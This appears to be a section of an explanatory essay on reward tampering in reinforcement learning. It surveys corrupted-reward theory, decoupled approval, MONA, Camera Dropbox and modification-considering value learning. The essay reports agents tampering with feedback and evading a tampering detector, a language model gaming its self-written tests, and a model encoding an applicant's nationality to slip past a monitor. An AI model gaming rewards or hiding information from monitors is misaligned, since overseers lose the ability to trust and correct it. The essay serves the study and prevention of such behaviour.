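Reward is poor evidence about a situation if the agent can get that reward only by being in the situation. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a household robot discovering that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. They give every state a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward that may differ from it.

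If observed rewards can differ from true rewards in any way, no agent can reliably learn the true rewards. For every possible world, there is another in which each true reward $R$ becomes $1 - R$ and a different corruption produces the same observed rewards. An agent behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. The robot can't rule out that the shower is truly good and the reward for baking cakes is false. The worst-case regret of any agent is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

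Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach every state, and high true rewards are common. In a construction with at most two corrupt states, the worst-case loss still approaches $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that designers have not made safe. With 100 such states, that limit is 0.99 out of a possible 1. This happens even to an agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence of true reward, because the agent can get information about a corrupt state only from that state. The chess agent's successors in the toy model avoided this difficulty because the ten candidate utility functions linked the value of one state to the values of others.

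The agent can do better if it can learn about one state while in another, for example from stories, from watching people, or from a supervisor's careful evaluation of another situation. Suppose at most $q$ states corrupt the reports that the agent receives there. The agent can then learn every true reward if it can receive reports about each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, correct reports always outnumber false ones, so three states are enough if one is corrupt. Under either condition, the agent's average regret falls to zero over time. For example, a care assistant could learn from a nurse, before touching the camera, that replaying old footage while the resident is ill has no value.

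Even with a separate channel, corruption must be limited. If every state corrupted the reports in the same way, the agent could never find out, and the impossibility result would still apply. The proof of learning also uses an agent that moves at random until it has received reports about every state from every place it needs to. In a world with 100 states and four actions, where any state is at most ten steps from any other on average, the paper's bound on the time required is about $4 \times 10^{19}$ steps. The agent must also be able to recover from anything it does along the way, which is a strong assumption in a home with a frail resident.

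### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) turned the idea of separate feedback into a training method for neural networks. A person rates an action, taking its long-term consequences into account, and training maximizes only the next rating. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the person to rate the other. Training then makes the *rated* action more or less likely.

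Suppose the agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The person rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score. If the score applies to the action the agent took, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so training favours tampering. If the agent instead asks about an action drawn independently of the one it takes, and the score applies to that action, it tampers half the time whichever action it asks about. The scores then average 6 for questions about working and 5 for questions about tampering, so training favours working by the correct margin of 1.

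In symbols, let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ the person's true rating and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The policy-gradient update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(\delta(s,k) + c\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

The expected effect of $c$ is zero because $c$ depends on the action taken and not on $k$, and the gradient term averages to zero over the policy's choices. This works even if the person doesn't recognize tampering.

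The argument assumes that tampering shifts the answers to all questions by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails when tampering improves the answers about tampering more than it improves other answers. For example, if the care assistant convinced the resident's daughter that old footage was good for her mother, she would rate the replay highly whenever the assistant asked about replays. The method also needs accurate ratings of actions that nobody has carried out, which may be harder to give than ratings of actions whose results people can see.

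Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks. The agent can change its feedback by pushing the blocks. The agent had to collect small apples worth 1 each and then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback ever differed from its true value by more than 10.

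| What training used | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Observed reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
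| True reward that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The agents in the first two rows also used Q-learning, so the fairest comparison is with the other Q-learning agents. Among these, switching to approval, with its one-step horizon, reduced tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling reduced it further to 12%. With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to the level of the agent trained on true reward, but the true return was about 7% lower than that agent's. The agent trained on true reward gained nothing from moving the blocks and presumably moved them by accident.

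The detector in the second row also failed once it became part of the objective. It caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The ratings in these experiments came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, not from people, so the approval was close to ideal. Training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate one by one. The results are averages over only two training runs. The experiments are good evidence that the method works with neural networks when the approval is accurate, but they don't show how to get accurate approval.

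### Training that looks only one step ahead

The approval agents without decoupling tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for the blocks. Training gave them no credit for moving into a position from which they could tamper later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, made this the basis of a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action $a_i$ by its own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow:

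$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence its present reward and the overseer's present opinion.

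Suppose the care assistant copies footage of a good day on Monday and plays it to the camera's software on Tuesday. Ordinary training reinforces the copying because it led to Tuesday's high score. Under MONA, the copying earns only what the overseer thinks it is worth on Monday. That is probably nothing, because the overseer would see no benefit in it, even without suspecting a trick. But if a suitable recording is already on the system, playing it is a single step with a high immediate reward, and MONA doesn't discourage it. Propping the resident up with a blanket and a book might also take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with other methods for this reason, and also acknowledge that long single steps are hard to evaluate.

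They tested the method on two tasks with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and part of its reward depended on passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, for instance ones that all had the same answer. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. In the other task, the model summarized a loan application and then decided on it, while a monitor looked for mentions of the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught it to pass on the nationality in a hidden code. These experiments show that MONA can be applied to language models, but they don't show how it performs on long tasks, because both tasks had only two steps.

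### Camera Dropbox

For longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used a small simulated world called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent moves boxes around a grid in view of a camera. The designers want the agent to score with one box, but it can get more reward by first putting a box in front of the camera and then scoring twice. Blocking the camera gives no reward by itself, so only an agent trained to value later rewards has an incentive to do it.

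In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) re-examined the results for a 4×4 grid with two boxes and up to 50 steps per episode. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA with an ideal overseer, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath took these numbers from the MONA team's released data and did not retrain the agents, so they confirm what the original researchers reported but are not independent evidence. He also reran a simpler version of the experiment that calculates the best policy directly.

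He then replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it would lead to blocking the camera, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, as Heath points out, so the absence of tampering is weak evidence that the overseer prevented it. The run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the tampering back.

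The second classifier also needs examples that people have labelled as tampering, so this design loses MONA's main advantage, which is that the overseer doesn't have to recognize tampering.

MONA's protection depends on the overseer forecasting how useful an action will be without seeing what happened. As approval depends more on outcomes, the method becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning, and Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step cheating could then return. This conflicts with the proposal to have people rate a chatbot's advice after they learn how it turned out. Waiting for the outcome corrects people's false expectations, but it also rewards the system for any earlier step that helped produce a good-looking outcome. Designers therefore have to decide whether mistaken forecasts or manipulated outcomes worry them more.

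The restriction reduces performance even with a good overseer. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer could not have predicted how good the move was, so training with MONA would not have taught the program to play it. Writing in early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for systems of that time, because they thought the risks it guards against were still limited. They also note that it removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a model that had acquired a tendency to cheat from another source might still plan ahead to do it.

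### Judging new experience by present values

Alex Turner's imagined robot didn't press its reward button because doing so would have trained it to care about something else. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) built a similar check into the training procedure.

Their agent has a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function, which estimates the total reward to come. When a new experience brings a reward that the model did not predict, the procedure makes two copies of the agent. It trains one with the new experience and one without it, for the same number of steps, and simulates how each would behave. It then scores both with the *original* agent's reward model and value function:

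$$\hat G = \hat r_0 + \gamma\,\hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{\,n-1}\,\hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^{\,n}\,\hat q_n$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the reward that the reward model predicts at step $t$, $n$ is the length of the simulation, and $\hat q_n$ is the value function's estimate of the discounted reward from step $n$ onwards. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the procedure discards the experience. Otherwise the agent learns from it as usual, and its reward model and value function gradually change too.

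Training both copies for a while is essential, because the check was unreliable when Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single update. The agent's behaviour changed only once its value function had begun to favour the cheating, and by then the standard for judging that behaviour had also shifted.

If the score is always within $\epsilon$ of the policy's true value, the procedure provably rejects any experience that would make the agent worse by more than $2\epsilon$, and never rejects one that would make it better by more than $2\epsilon$. This guarantee covers each decision separately, so small losses could still add up over many decisions.

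Three of their seven tests used simulated robots whose rewards contained a fault that random movements were unlikely to trigger.

| Robot and task | Source of false reward | Increase in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot that should move forward | Hard footfalls at high speed overload a motion sensor | 3.0 times |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot that should move forward | A speed sensor misreads when the front of the body is close to the ground | 4.2 times |
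| Reacher, an arm that should reach a target | Holding still in one small region for 15 steps presses a hidden button | 1.8 times |

Robots trained the ordinary way pursued the false rewards in each case. With the check, the robots' true performance was about as good as when they were trained on the correct reward, over ten runs per task. HalfCheetah's average was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. An agent that stopped learning after its early random experience did much worse, so the check did not protect the robots merely by keeping them from learning.

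However, a simpler method accounts for much of this success. Opryshko and colleagues also froze the reward model after the early, fault-free experience. The agent then learned from all later experience, with the frozen model's predictions replacing the observed rewards. On average, it did as well as an agent trained on the correct reward in five of the seven tasks, including all three robot tasks. In one Ant run, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model and its true performance collapsed. The locomotion tests therefore support learning a reward before the agent can reach the fault, but they are only weak evidence that comparing two copies adds anything.

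The comparison mattered more in a grid task called Absent Supervisor. The shortest route in this task crosses a forbidden square, and the agent loses reward for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. With the frozen model and no check, nine of ten agents did worse than the worst agent trained on the correct reward. With the check added, the agents did as well as those trained on the correct reward.

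The method needs early experience without any cheating, because the agent learns its first values from that experience. Without it, the agent cheated as much as an ordinary one. The check also doesn't correct values that are already wrong. A boat-racing agent that had learned to value collecting bonuses would accept experiences that taught it to circle for them and never finish the race. The check became less reliable when the researchers added more supervisors to Absent Supervisor, which changed only how it looked, because the reward model then made larger errors.

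The robots' false rewards came from faulty measurements, but the robots still observed their own bodies accurately. In a fourth grid task, Tomato Watering, the observations themselves are wrong. The agent should water tomatoes that dry out at random, but it can step into a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato. A copy of the agent that has learned to stand in the bucket would appear to have a perfect garden, so it would score well by the original agent's values. The check prevented this only because Opryshko and colleagues gave it a simulator that tracked the real tomatoes. For scoring, they used the environment's true dynamics in six of the seven tasks and tried a learned world model only in a simple box-moving task.
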